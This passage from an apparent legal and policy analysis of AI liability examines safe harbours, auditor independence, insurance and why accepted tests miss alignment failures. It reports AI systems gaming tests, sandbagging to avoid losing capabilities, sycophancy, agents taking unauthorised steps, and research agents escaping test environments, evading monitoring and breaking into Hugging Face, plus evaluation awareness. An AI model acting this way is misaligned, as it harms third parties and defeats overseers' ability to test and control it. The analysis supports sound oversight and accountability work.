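The main argument for safe harbours is that companies do not know how much testing is enough. A developer may have to wait years for a court to decide whether 300 tests without a failure were adequate, and the ruling may not help developers of other products. A clear standard would give companies a target and a reason to pay for meeting it. Academics and other experts who supported the original SB 813 also argued that independent specialists could keep standards up to date more easily than government agencies.

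In its analysis, the Judiciary Committee warned of a "check-the-box" approach, in which developers do only what certification requires. Suppose the certifier tests dosing software only on adults, and a £50,000 trial on children would prevent £200,000 of injuries. If the developer has complete immunity, paying for the trial would not reduce its liability. The committee also worried that deployers would avoid examining certified products, because they could lose their protection if they knew about a danger. Company boards have a similar incentive under *Caremark*.

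Earlier safe harbours give some idea of what to expect. In 2018 Ohio gave companies a defence to certain lawsuits over data breaches if they had a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Utah passed a similar law in 2021. Connecticut's law, passed the same year, protects companies only from punitive damages, so victims can still recover their losses.

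There is little evidence that these safe harbours work. Published court decisions applying Ohio's defence appear to be rare, and nobody seems to have shown that the law reduced breaches. The defence also gives companies less certainty than they might expect, because they still have to prove that their programme reasonably conformed to the framework, and the other side can dispute this at length. A checklist is also easier to write for cybersecurity than for reliance on AI. Specialists broadly agree that companies should install security updates and keep backups, but no comparable list of measures stops a language model from agreeing with a mistaken doctor.

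Research on medical malpractice suggests that a safe harbour may rarely decide a case. Kachalia and colleagues (2014) reviewed 266 malpractice claims in Oregon and estimated that protecting doctors who followed clinical guidelines would have changed the outcome in only about 1%. They thought the greater benefit might come from encouraging doctors to follow the guidelines. An AI safe harbour could also help mainly by encouraging people to follow its standard, but only if that standard includes tests that prevent harm.

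### Who pays the auditor

A certificate is worth little if the auditor fears losing the client. The Judiciary Committee expected competing certifiers to lower their standards to attract business. Good evidence for this worry comes from industrial pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own auditors.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories. Under the normal system, auditors reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements showed that about 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy.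 These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show which change mattered most. Auditing a language model is also harder than measuring smoke, because there may be no agreed measurement to recheck. That probably makes independence more important, since an auditor has more room to give a favourable judgment.

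California's rules address the more obvious conflicts of interest. Under SB 813, designated auditors can accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out the audits it covers after that, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). AB 1405 also bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it, according to CalMatters. A company can still hire a more lenient auditor the following year. Developers in Illinois also hire their own auditors.

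There may also be too few auditors. In a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures. These groups opposed AB 1405 and had an interest in saying so, but the committee also saw the lack of a robust framework for auditors as the main obstacle. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few of these may exist for AI by 2028.

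According to the Assembly committee, Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend financially on any one developer. This resembles the central fund in the Gujarat experiment. The experiment's results suggest that someone other than the developer should also choose the auditor, and that a second team should repeat a sample of the tests.

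## How liability changes what gets tested

The yearly audits in Illinois will cover only a few large developers. Elsewhere, the pressure to test mostly has to come from customers, insurers and courts. It usually starts with the deployer, because that is who the injured person knows. If a patient sues the clinic over an overdose, the clinic might question its vendor more closely, ask for a warranty, or find that its insurer wants test results. During the lawsuit, it might obtain the developer's internal documents or make the developer pay part of the damages. Any of these could give the developer a reason to change its tests, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

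### Procurement questions and contract terms

Most of the evidence that buyers ask about testing comes from companies that sell testing. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) tells businesses to expect questions from boards, customers and procurement teams, and presents AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, as the way to answer them. *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?* makes a similar prediction and invites readers to book an assessment. Both predictions may be right, but both sellers profit if readers believe them. The FTC's case against Rite Aid is more independent evidence, and it alleges that the company never asked either of its two vendors for test results.

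Contracts give developers little reason to test on a customer's behalf. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Other providers offer comparable terms, typically without a performance warranty. Even large companies report accepting terms they would refuse from other suppliers, because so few developers sell frontier models. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that courts rejected similar disclaimers for physical products decades ago, but not for software.

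Copyright is an exception. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to indemnify customers against intellectual property claims, so they have a direct reason to test whether their models reproduce protected text. They don't promise this for claims over injuries, discrimination or actions an AI agent takes on its own.

These caps bind only the customer who agreed to them. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) treats liability to people who choose to rely on an agent separately from developers' and deployers' liability to outsiders. An overdosed patient is an outsider to the software contract and can sue the developer for the full loss if the developer owed the patient a duty of care.

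### What insurers require

Insurers have to pay when things go wrong, so they have good reason to ask what a company has tested, and a few do. According to CSIS, the reinsurer Munich Re has sold a policy since 2018 that pays out if a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level, and it insures a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Another insurer, Beazley, asks structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. These examples are evidence that insurance can lead to testing, but the market is small, and the specialist policies pay at most $25–50 million per customer.

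Most of the industry, however, is moving towards excluding AI from cover. Standard wording that lets American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies took effect on 1 January 2026. In April, The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage. One insurer's wording bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover if a claimant merely alleges that it used AI. An insurer may also obtain permission for an exclusion without using it. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to use one.

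CSIS wants governments to license private organisations to verify AI systems. Fathom, the sponsor of California's SB 813, developed that idea and sponsored the CSIS research. The CSIS paper acknowledges that two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, consider fears about insurance cover for AI exaggerated or unwarranted, partly because existing policies pay some claims.

An insurance exclusion has a mixed effect on testing. A company that loses its cover has to bear the whole loss, which makes prevention more valuable. But no underwriter will ask to see its tests, and a small company may just hope that nothing happens.

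AIUC-1 is the most ambitious attempt to link insurance to testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, publishes the standard and requires certification before it will insure an agent, with outside testing every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, became a policyholder in February 2026. Certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and misuses, according to AI News' *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment*. That figure is hard to interpret without the pass mark. The standard also requires restricting unsafe tool calls (tool calls are actions an agent takes through other software), so it at least partly addresses agents that exceed their task.

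At least one company has therefore put its product through outside tests and obtained insurance as a result. The only evidence on whether certified agents do less harm comes from people with a commercial interest in certification. In Fortune (2025), AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist compared the company's role to independent crash testing of cars. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, draws a parallel with fire insurance in Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia. Two of the three founded AIUC and the third is its consultant. BSI promises "credible, independent evidence" in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, but it sells part of the audit. Nobody appears to have published insurance claims data comparing certified agents with uncertified ones.

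Insurance against cyberattacks is a discouraging precedent. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, found that insurers relied on long questionnaires that often missed how a company had set up its defences. Closer inspection risked driving customers to competitors. Insurers therefore set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security saved little. However, Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) standard.

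Both accounts are plausible, because an insurer can easily check whether a company uses a second login step. AI insurers will probably also favour precautions they can easily verify, such as human approval for large payments. They may do much less to encourage difficult evaluations whose results an underwriter cannot interpret.

Insurance also depends on the threat of lawsuits. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, argues that insurance without liability is unlikely to make companies bear the costs they impose on others. A developer that expects no claims has little reason to buy a policy or to pass a test to qualify for one.

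### Disclosure and claims for contribution

Courts can force the disclosure of test records, as the Horizon litigation and the *Arteaga* ruling showed. It is less clear whether this changes what developers test. Disclosure also usually requires a lawsuit. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test escaped their sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked for a full log of what the models had done. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS described the dispute.

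Such incidents may still raise the standard of care. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. This is a consultant's opinion rather than a finding, but it is reasonable, because a developer could now hardly argue that nobody had thought of a model leaving its test environment.

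Contribution claims have the least evidence behind them. No court appears to have ordered the developer of a general-purpose model to share a deployer's damages. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a graph to help courts trace fault through developers, companies that adapt a model, deployers and users. It would treat an AI system's safety design as a proxy for the care taken in building it, which would make the developer's tests directly relevant. Even if courts adopted this method, liability caps would still limit what a deployer could recover.

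### Care that a court cannot observe

Even a developer that expects to be sued may not run the most useful tests. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, explains that a company escapes liability under negligence if it takes the care that the court requires, and a court can require only the care it knows about and can assess. It may not know how often a driver checked the mirrors, or whether a construction firm clearly needed a newer crane. In one of Shavell's examples, a court may be unaware that a blasting company could have used a new test to predict dangers, so the company has no legal reason to use it.

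Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. The court only needs to know the size of the harm and who caused it. This gives the company a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including precautions that courts don't know about.

Under a negligence rule, companies also have little reason to limit how much they do. If a company has passed the tests the court expects, it can run twice as many agents and cause twice as many accidents without paying for any of them. *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) is mainly about this problem.

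### A $200,000 evaluation

Suppose a company has spent $50,000 on an accuracy test for a new agent, and there is still a 3% chance that the agent will cause a $20 million harm. For another $200,000, including repairs, the company could evaluate whether the agent exceeds its instructions, which would cut the chance to 1%. The expected loss would fall from $600,000 to $200,000. The evaluation therefore saves $400,000 and is well worth buying under Learned Hand's formula. But the court has never heard of such evaluations and accepts the accuracy test as reasonable care. The company's expected costs are:

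| | Testing | Damages under negligence | Total under negligence | Damages under strict liability | Total under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy test only | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $600,000 | $650,000 |
| Accuracy test and evaluation | $250,000 | $0 | $250,000 | $200,000 | $450,000 |

The company has no reason to buy the evaluation under a negligence rule, because doing so adds $200,000 to its costs without removing any liability. Under strict liability, buying the evaluation saves the company a net $200,000.

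The result for negligence changes if the company is unsure what the court will accept. Corporate Compliance Insights expects American courts to assemble the standard of care for AI from a patchwork of sources, so this uncertainty is likely. If the probability that the court will hold the company negligent for skipping the evaluation is q, the company's expected damages without it are q × $600,000. Buying the evaluation is cheaper once q exceeds one third. Expert witnesses and published standards can therefore change what gets tested by raising q, even before any court has ruled.

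However, negligence liability can fail to encourage a worthwhile evaluation even when the court knows all about it. Suppose the evaluation costs $150,000, cuts the chance of harm from 3% to 2%, and saves $200,000 in expected losses. It is worth buying, but it would prevent only one in three of the harms that occur without it. A claimant with no better evidence therefore cannot show that the evaluation would probably have prevented their harm, and loses on causation.

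Strict liability can also fail to give a company a financial reason to test. If the company has only $5 million and no insurance, it can't pay more than that, so the original evaluation reduces its expected payments by only $100,000. The evaluation costs $200,000, which makes sense only if the company has at least $10 million at stake. Even a wealthy company wouldn't buy the evaluation if fewer than half of such harms led to a successful claim. Insurance would also remove the incentive if the premium were the same with or without the evaluation.

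The evaluation may also go undone because its benefit is spread across many companies. If 40 deployers of one model would each save $10,000 from it, none of them will pay $200,000 for it alone, even though together they would save $400,000. The developer could do it once for everyone, but has less reason to because its contracts cap what it owes them. Safety research has the same problem on a larger scale, because competitors benefit from it without paying. A strong supporter of liability, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, accepts that liability alone cannot solve this.

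If only one party can bear the loss, Dari Mattiacci's *On the Definitions of Care and Activity Level* would assign it to the party whose precautions matter more and are harder for a court to verify. For a hidden flaw in a model, that party is usually the developer, but it may be the deployer if the harm depended on how closely staff checked each output.

### Reasons not to look

A company may avoid testing because it fears what the test will find, as well as because of the expense. Wagner (1997) described this problem for chemicals in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*. More than 80% of the chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research, and Wagner blamed liability law in part. A person suing over cancer had to produce scientific evidence that the product could cause it. If the manufacturer had done no research, there was usually no such evidence, and Wagner calls the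 result "immunity for ignorance". A manufacturer that did investigate might supply the claimant's best evidence, and could not be sure that even exemplary testing would protect it in court.

A National Research Council comparison suggests that legal requirements strongly affect how much testing gets done. Among products subject to testing rules, researchers could at least partly assess the health hazards of 94% of pesticides, 92% of drugs and 95% of food additives, compared with about 10% of unregulated chemicals. Regulators choose which products to control partly by how dangerous the products look, which may explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

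Wagner's argument also weakens the case for strict liability. In a 1992 article, Shavell argued that strict liability would lead companies to gather the right amount of information about risk. Wagner replied that this assumes claimants can get the evidence from a source other than the manufacturer. Even under strict liability, a claimant has to prove that the product caused the harm, and the only useful tests may be ones the manufacturer never ran.

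How far this applies to AI depends on the harm. Wagner accepts that the problem is smaller for injuries that appear immediately, and an overdose is fairly easy to trace to a dose. If a sycophantic chatbot gradually reinforces a patient's mistaken beliefs, causation could be as hard to prove as it is for a slow-acting chemical. But outsiders can often test a chatbot for far less than a long animal study costs.

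Suppose the $200,000 evaluation uncovers a flaw that would cost $1 million to repair, and the repair would prevent only $400,000 in expected harm. Leaving the flaw alone is defensible under the formula. But if someone is hurt, the jury will see a report proving that the company knew about the flaw, and may award punitive damages. A company that expected this might choose not to order the evaluation. Wagner (2004) adds that companies facing high stakes spend money on discrediting public research. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2024) describes how many companies have reduced their liability by controlling what scientists learn about their products.

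The most direct reply is to make failure to test a wrong in itself. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* (Lin, 2010) proposes treating it as a public nuisance, so that courts could order testing before anyone could prove an injury. The law professor Alexandra Lahav has proposed a "knowledge remedy" that would make defendants produce research. Schachtman Law's *The Knowledge Remedy Proposal*, a post on a lawyer's blog, objects that a single study rarely settles causation and that drug companies already test extensively. Neither objection is strong for AI agents, since experiments on them are often cheap to repeat and few laws require developers to test them. A more serious difficulty is that a judge would have to decide which tests to order.

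Existing doctrines only partly address companies that avoid testing. American courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge, but in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court required proof that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A company that never looked closely enough to become suspicious would escape this rule. Negligence is stricter because a court can ask what the company should have known. Courts can also hold missing evidence against a company (an adverse inference), but this, like the EU's disclosure rule, does not reach a company that never ran the test.

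Legal privilege makes testing safer for the company. American lawyers can often keep an internal audit confidential if they commission it to give legal advice or prepare for litigation. But other people then learn less from the audit. Schwarcz and Wolff report that lawyers supplied by cyber insurers to oversee investigations sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place. As a result, the insurers lacked reliable data on which safeguards worked.

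Aviation has a better arrangement for disclosure. American pilots and air traffic controllers submit tens of thousands of near-miss reports a year to a system that removes identifying details and gives those who report limited protection from enforcement. CSIS proposes a similar database for AI incidents. It would reduce the penalty for disclosing what an evaluation found, though it would not require anyone to run one.

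### Users, catastrophes and accident rates

All of this assumes that deployers face liability. Andrew Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, doubts that they often will. As Lawfare explains, a claim against a user is about careless use of a system that someone else trained. Selbst argues that users often cannot foresee a particular AI error or judge the output well enough to catch it, so a court may find that they acted reasonably. The victim then gets nothing from the user, and the user has no reason to demand better tests. The cases on invented citations show that courts hold users responsible for errors that are easy to check. Selbst's concern is more convincing for omissions and for readings of scans, which a radiologist cannot check by looking up the answer.

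Gabriel Weil, another law professor, would put more of the cost on developers. He argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that courts should treat the development of frontier AI as abnormally dangerous, like blasting, and apply strict liability. One obstacle, according to Shavell's article, is that American courts normally reserve this kind of strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Even a single company's activity can count as common if it is pervasive, as electricity lines are. More than a billion people use AI, so developing it might count as common too. Shavell would abolish the requirement that the activity be uncommon, which no other country appears to have, but American courts have not done so.

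Weil also proposes punitive damages to address disasters too large for any company or insurer to pay for, since a bankrupt company has no financial reason to prevent further harm. Suppose the flaw behind a 1% chance of a $20 million accident also creates a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 million. If courts added $100 million in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened, the 1% chance of paying them would add the same $1 million to the company's expected costs before any catastrophe.

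The calculation depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the true chance is one in 100,000, the award should be $1 billion, which is 50 times the harm. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten or more times the harm will rarely be constitutional. The approach also works only if small accidents and catastrophes have the same causes. Otherwise, developers would learn to prevent only the small accidents.

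*Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) proposes keeping negligence but changing how courts measure it. An AI system would be negligent if it caused injuries more often than the average for everyone doing the same activity, human and AI together. Suppose people drive 90 million miles with two accidents per million, and AI systems drive 10 million miles with one per million. The combined rate is 1.9, so an AI system with a rate of 1.5 would not be negligent. If AI systems later drive 90% of the miles, the combined rate falls to 1.1 and the same system would be negligent. Diamantis objects to strict liability because it would "dampen innovation", in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*.

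This standard partly answers Shavell's criticism, because the court counts accidents instead of judging tests, and a developer gets credit for any precaution that works. The incentive weakens once a system is safely below the average. The standard also needs many accidents and a common unit such as miles driven, which an agent handling a company's correspondence does not have. It is even less useful for rare disasters. If 100 companies each launched an agent with a 3% chance of a $20 million harm, about 97 would have perfect records. If all 100 had bought the evaluation, about 99 would, so a perfect record is very weak evidence that a company bought it.

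## Whether accepted evidence reveals alignment-relevant failures

A company can pay for more testing and still choose tests that miss alignment-relevant failures. Most of the evidence that courts and regulators accept compares a system's outputs with answers known to be right. This comparison works well for arithmetic and for tumours that a biopsy later confirms. It works much less well for alignment-relevant failures, because the output may be correct, or look correct, even when the system produced it in a way nobody would have approved of.

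### Five kinds of failure

Five of these failures matter most to people who rely on a system:

- **Sycophancy** is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. State attorneys general, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General, define it as a model that "single-mindedly pursues human approval".
- **Deception** means giving someone a false picture, by a statement or an omission, when the system has information that contradicts it. The law of deceit asks what a person knew or intended. Software has no legal state of mind, so researchers compare what a system reported with what its logs contain.
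- **Test gaming**, also called reward hacking, means scoring well without doing the task. An agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests.
- **Exceeding the assigned task** means taking steps that nobody authorised, even towards a goal that somebody did.
- **Deliberate underperformance**, or sandbagging, means scoring lower on a test than the system is able to.

| Failure | Accuracy validation | Human review | Monitoring | An evaluation that could expose it |
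|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Misses it if the questions are neutral | Weak, because the reviewer may hold the view that the system is endorsing | Complaints help, but approval ratings can mislead | Ask each question with and without a wrong suggestion |
| Deception | Catches it only where the true answer is known | Works if the reviewer can check the source | Works if logs record what the system did | Put an obstacle in the task and compare the report with the log |
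| Test gaming | Misses it, and may reward it | Works if someone looks at how the system got the result | Works if someone reads the logs | Include tasks that have no honest solution |
| Exceeding the task | Misses it if the final result is right | Weak, because reviewers usually see results and not steps | The best of the three, if logs cover every action | Leave a tempting but forbidden shortcut |
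| Deliberate underperformance | Mistakes it for ordinary weakness | Weak for the same reason | Gives a hint if the system does better in use than in tests | Compare scores when doing well has a cost and when it does not |

Sycophancy is probably the easiest failure to test for. Suppose the clinic's dosing software is wrong in 1% of neutrally worded cases, but accepts a doctor's confident wrong suggestion 30% of the time. If doctors confidently suggest a wrong dose in 4% of cases, the software will endorse about 12 wrong doses per 1,000 patients, on top of about 10 ordinary errors. An accuracy test that uses only neutrally worded cases would miss those 12. Doctors are unlikely to catch them either, because the software has confirmed their suggestion.

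The clinic could take old cases with known answers, add a confident but wrong suggestion to each, and count how often the software's recommended dose changes. If the suggestion changes the dose only 5% of the time, 60 cases are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one change.

Deliberate underperformance is less of a worry for the clinic, which would reject a system that did badly. It matters more when a developer uses low scores to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke et al., 2024) tested several models on multiplication. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, got 99% of the answers right when it had a reason to do well. Its score fell to 34% when a document available to it indicated that a high score would lead developers to remove its arithmetic skills. Someone who saw only the lower score would have concluded that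 the model was bad at multiplication.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and on 2 May published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an unusually frank account of its testing.

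OpenAI ran automated evaluations of the model's maths, coding, chat performance and personality, and experts spent time using the model. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers about subjects such as suicide and health. Finally, the company gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, preferences and usage.

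The automated results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update. But no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, even though people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

The user trial was arguably worse than no test at all. It measured users' approval, which a sycophantic model is good at winning, so it probably helped the faulty version pass. Users' approval probably also helped cause the fault. OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model, and thinks this helped weaken the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

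Some expert testers also said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable metrics over their impressions. It now describes that as the wrong decision and says it will block launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good.

Monitoring, however, did work, because by the Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. This is evidence for ordinary monitoring, but a clinic with 40 users would have had far less to go on than OpenAI, whose *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at the time at 500 million people a week. The clinic would also not have known to look, because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it. A deployer that had carefully tested ChatGPT in March was unknowingly relying on a different model by the last weekend of April.

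### How the lawsuits plead inadequate testing

The best-known lawsuit about GPT-4o is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Adam Raine's parents filed in California in August 2025. Adam, who was 16, had died by suicide that April after long conversations with ChatGPT. The sycophantic update cannot have played a part, because it came about two weeks after his death. The lawsuit's complaint about testing concerns the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024.

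Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, describes Adam's case and makes the same accusation. It alleges that OpenAI brought the launch forward to beat Google by a day, replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation, and let its chief executive, Sam Altman, overrule safety staff who wanted more time. The state lists offering a dangerous product "without adequate safety testing" among the practices it considers unfair under its consumer protection law. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a private lawsuit, also refers to months of safety testing compressed into one week.

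One week of testing might well look bad to a jury, but it only shows how much effort the developer made. A claimant in negligence also has to show what better testing would have found. A more specific allegation would name the missing evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. A claimant could argue that a careful developer would have tested conversations of several hundred messages before launch and found the problem.

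The states have sought more than damages. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies in December 2025 demanding more rigorous testing. On 14 October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI separately in their own state courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and of misleading consumers about its safety. OpenAI points to its parental controls and other protections for young users.

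Some of the states' demands would also restrict work on self-improving models unless the models can be shown to be aligned with human values. If a judge granted such an order, an alignment evaluation would become a legal condition of developing them. The judge would then have to decide what counts as showing alignment, and there is no agreed test for it.

OpenAI's account of April 2025 could be useful evidence, but Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars a claimant from using a repair made after an accident to prove negligence. Many states have a similar rule. Evidence that OpenAI later added sycophancy evaluations may therefore be inadmissible for that purpose, although a claimant could use it to show that such tests were feasible if OpenAI disputed this. Many federal courts treat a company's analysis of what went wrong differently from the repair, so OpenAI's admission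 that it had no such test at launch has a better chance of reaching a jury.

How courts will treat a missing evaluation is still hard to predict. Mark Walters lost his defamation case against OpenAI partly because he named no precaution that the company had omitted, so a claimant who can name one could have a stronger case. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a mother's claims against a chatbot company over her son's death to proceed, but at that early stage the court did not have to decide how much testing was enough.

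Other cases may end before anyone examines the tests. A woman whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI because the gunman had used ChatGPT. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company wants the case dismissed because, it argues, it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the parties also disagree about whether the constitutional right to free speech protects the company. If OpenAI wins on either point, the court will not need to consider its testing.

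Sycophancy also makes it harder to judge whether the user's own reliance was reasonable. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). A defendant would normally argue that a reasonable person checks medical advice with a doctor. But if an evaluation showed that the model tends to adapt its advice to a user's beliefs, the claimant could reply that the product made him less likely to check.

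### Agents that exceeded their tasks

A sycophantic chatbot's output causes harm only if somebody acts on it, but an agent acts by itself, so its failures can cause harm before anyone has relied on an output.

Yao analyses two incidents from early 2026. In the first, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay, and eventually spent nearly €4,000 to attend. In the second, a volunteer software maintainer rejected an agent's code, and the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him that its operator had not reviewed. In both cases a person had authorised the general goal but not the step that caused the trouble. A test of whether agents can book meetings or fix bugs would not have shown that they might take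 such unauthorised steps.

The most serious known incident is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which began during OpenAI's hacking tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the break-in to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. Agents that should have worked separately found ways to exchange messages, reach the internet and get into other companies' systems. In some of their written reasoning, the agents described the intrusion as arguably unauthorised, but they continued.

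Test gaming was the main cause. The agents were looking for solutions to the test, but many of its tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. Most agents had already found answers by cheating. They kept hacking for days because they had read a public version of the test, which also checked the method. OpenAI's version did not check the method, so the extra hacking could not have raised their scores.

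A validation report that gave only the score would have counted those stolen answers as successes. The logs contained better evidence, but nobody connected it in time. In late May, one team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know what those messages meant, and testing resumed after repairs. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, more than a week after agents had obtained Hugging Face credentials. When the company later searched its training records with better tools, it found that similar cheating had been increasing for some time.

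The day before it disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI reported that it had paused another unreleased model, which had escaped its test environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). In a separate test by the security firm Irregular, someone had accidentally left the environment connected to the internet. OpenAI says its model broke into a real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the simulation.

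Fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They cited press reports of earlier red flags, including disconnected monitoring systems, staff who struggled to keep up with the data, and notes in which an agent apparently left instructions for escaping the company's controls. They told OpenAI to preserve its records on evaluations, safeguards and employees' concerns, and warned that it could face court sanctions if it didn't.

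They also asked the company to stop running hacking evaluations of this kind until it showed that it could run them safely. This is understandable after what happened, but it means the law may treat the same evaluation as both a precaution and a hazard. A developer that stops testing whether its models can break into computers will know less about models it still intends to release. Requiring secure test environments would be better than discouraging the tests.

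Several senators from both parties responded by calling for civil and criminal liability for those who make or use advanced models. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports their argument that this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Civil liability probably would, but criminal liability is harder to design. Serious crimes usually require knowledge or recklessness, and a developer that has evaluated its model knows more than one that has not. A law that punished knowledge alone would therefore give developers another reason not to test.

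In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. Under negligence, victims of a careful company's agent would go uncompensated, although reasonable care has never eliminated the risk of driving either. Yao would keep negligence for many cases but define reasonable care more precisely. An agent should ask for confirmation before any high-risk step, show how uncertain it is, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can alter without detection.

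A judge could check fairly easily whether a product has these features, but checking whether they work is harder. A confirmation screen that users click through 200 times a day would not have stopped much. The attorneys general also allege that OpenAI had monitoring that somebody had disconnected. These features need their own tests, in which the tester gives the agent a good reason to cross a boundary and checks whether anything stops it.

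### When a model can recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run their pollution controls fully during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the difference by measuring emissions while driving.

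Evaluation awareness in an AI model can arise from training without anyone intending it, but it undermines a test in the same way as the software Volkswagen's engineers wrote on purpose. Evaluation awareness also makes the "sufficiently similar" circumstances in the draft note to Rule 707 harder to achieve. A hospital might test a model with the same kinds of patients, scanner and illness as in real use, but with tidier case notes. If the model behaves differently when the notes look artificial, the test differs from real use in the respect that matters.

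Suppose a model fails in 2% of real uses but in only 0.1% of tests that it recognises. If it recognises every test, the chance that 300 tests show no failure is

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

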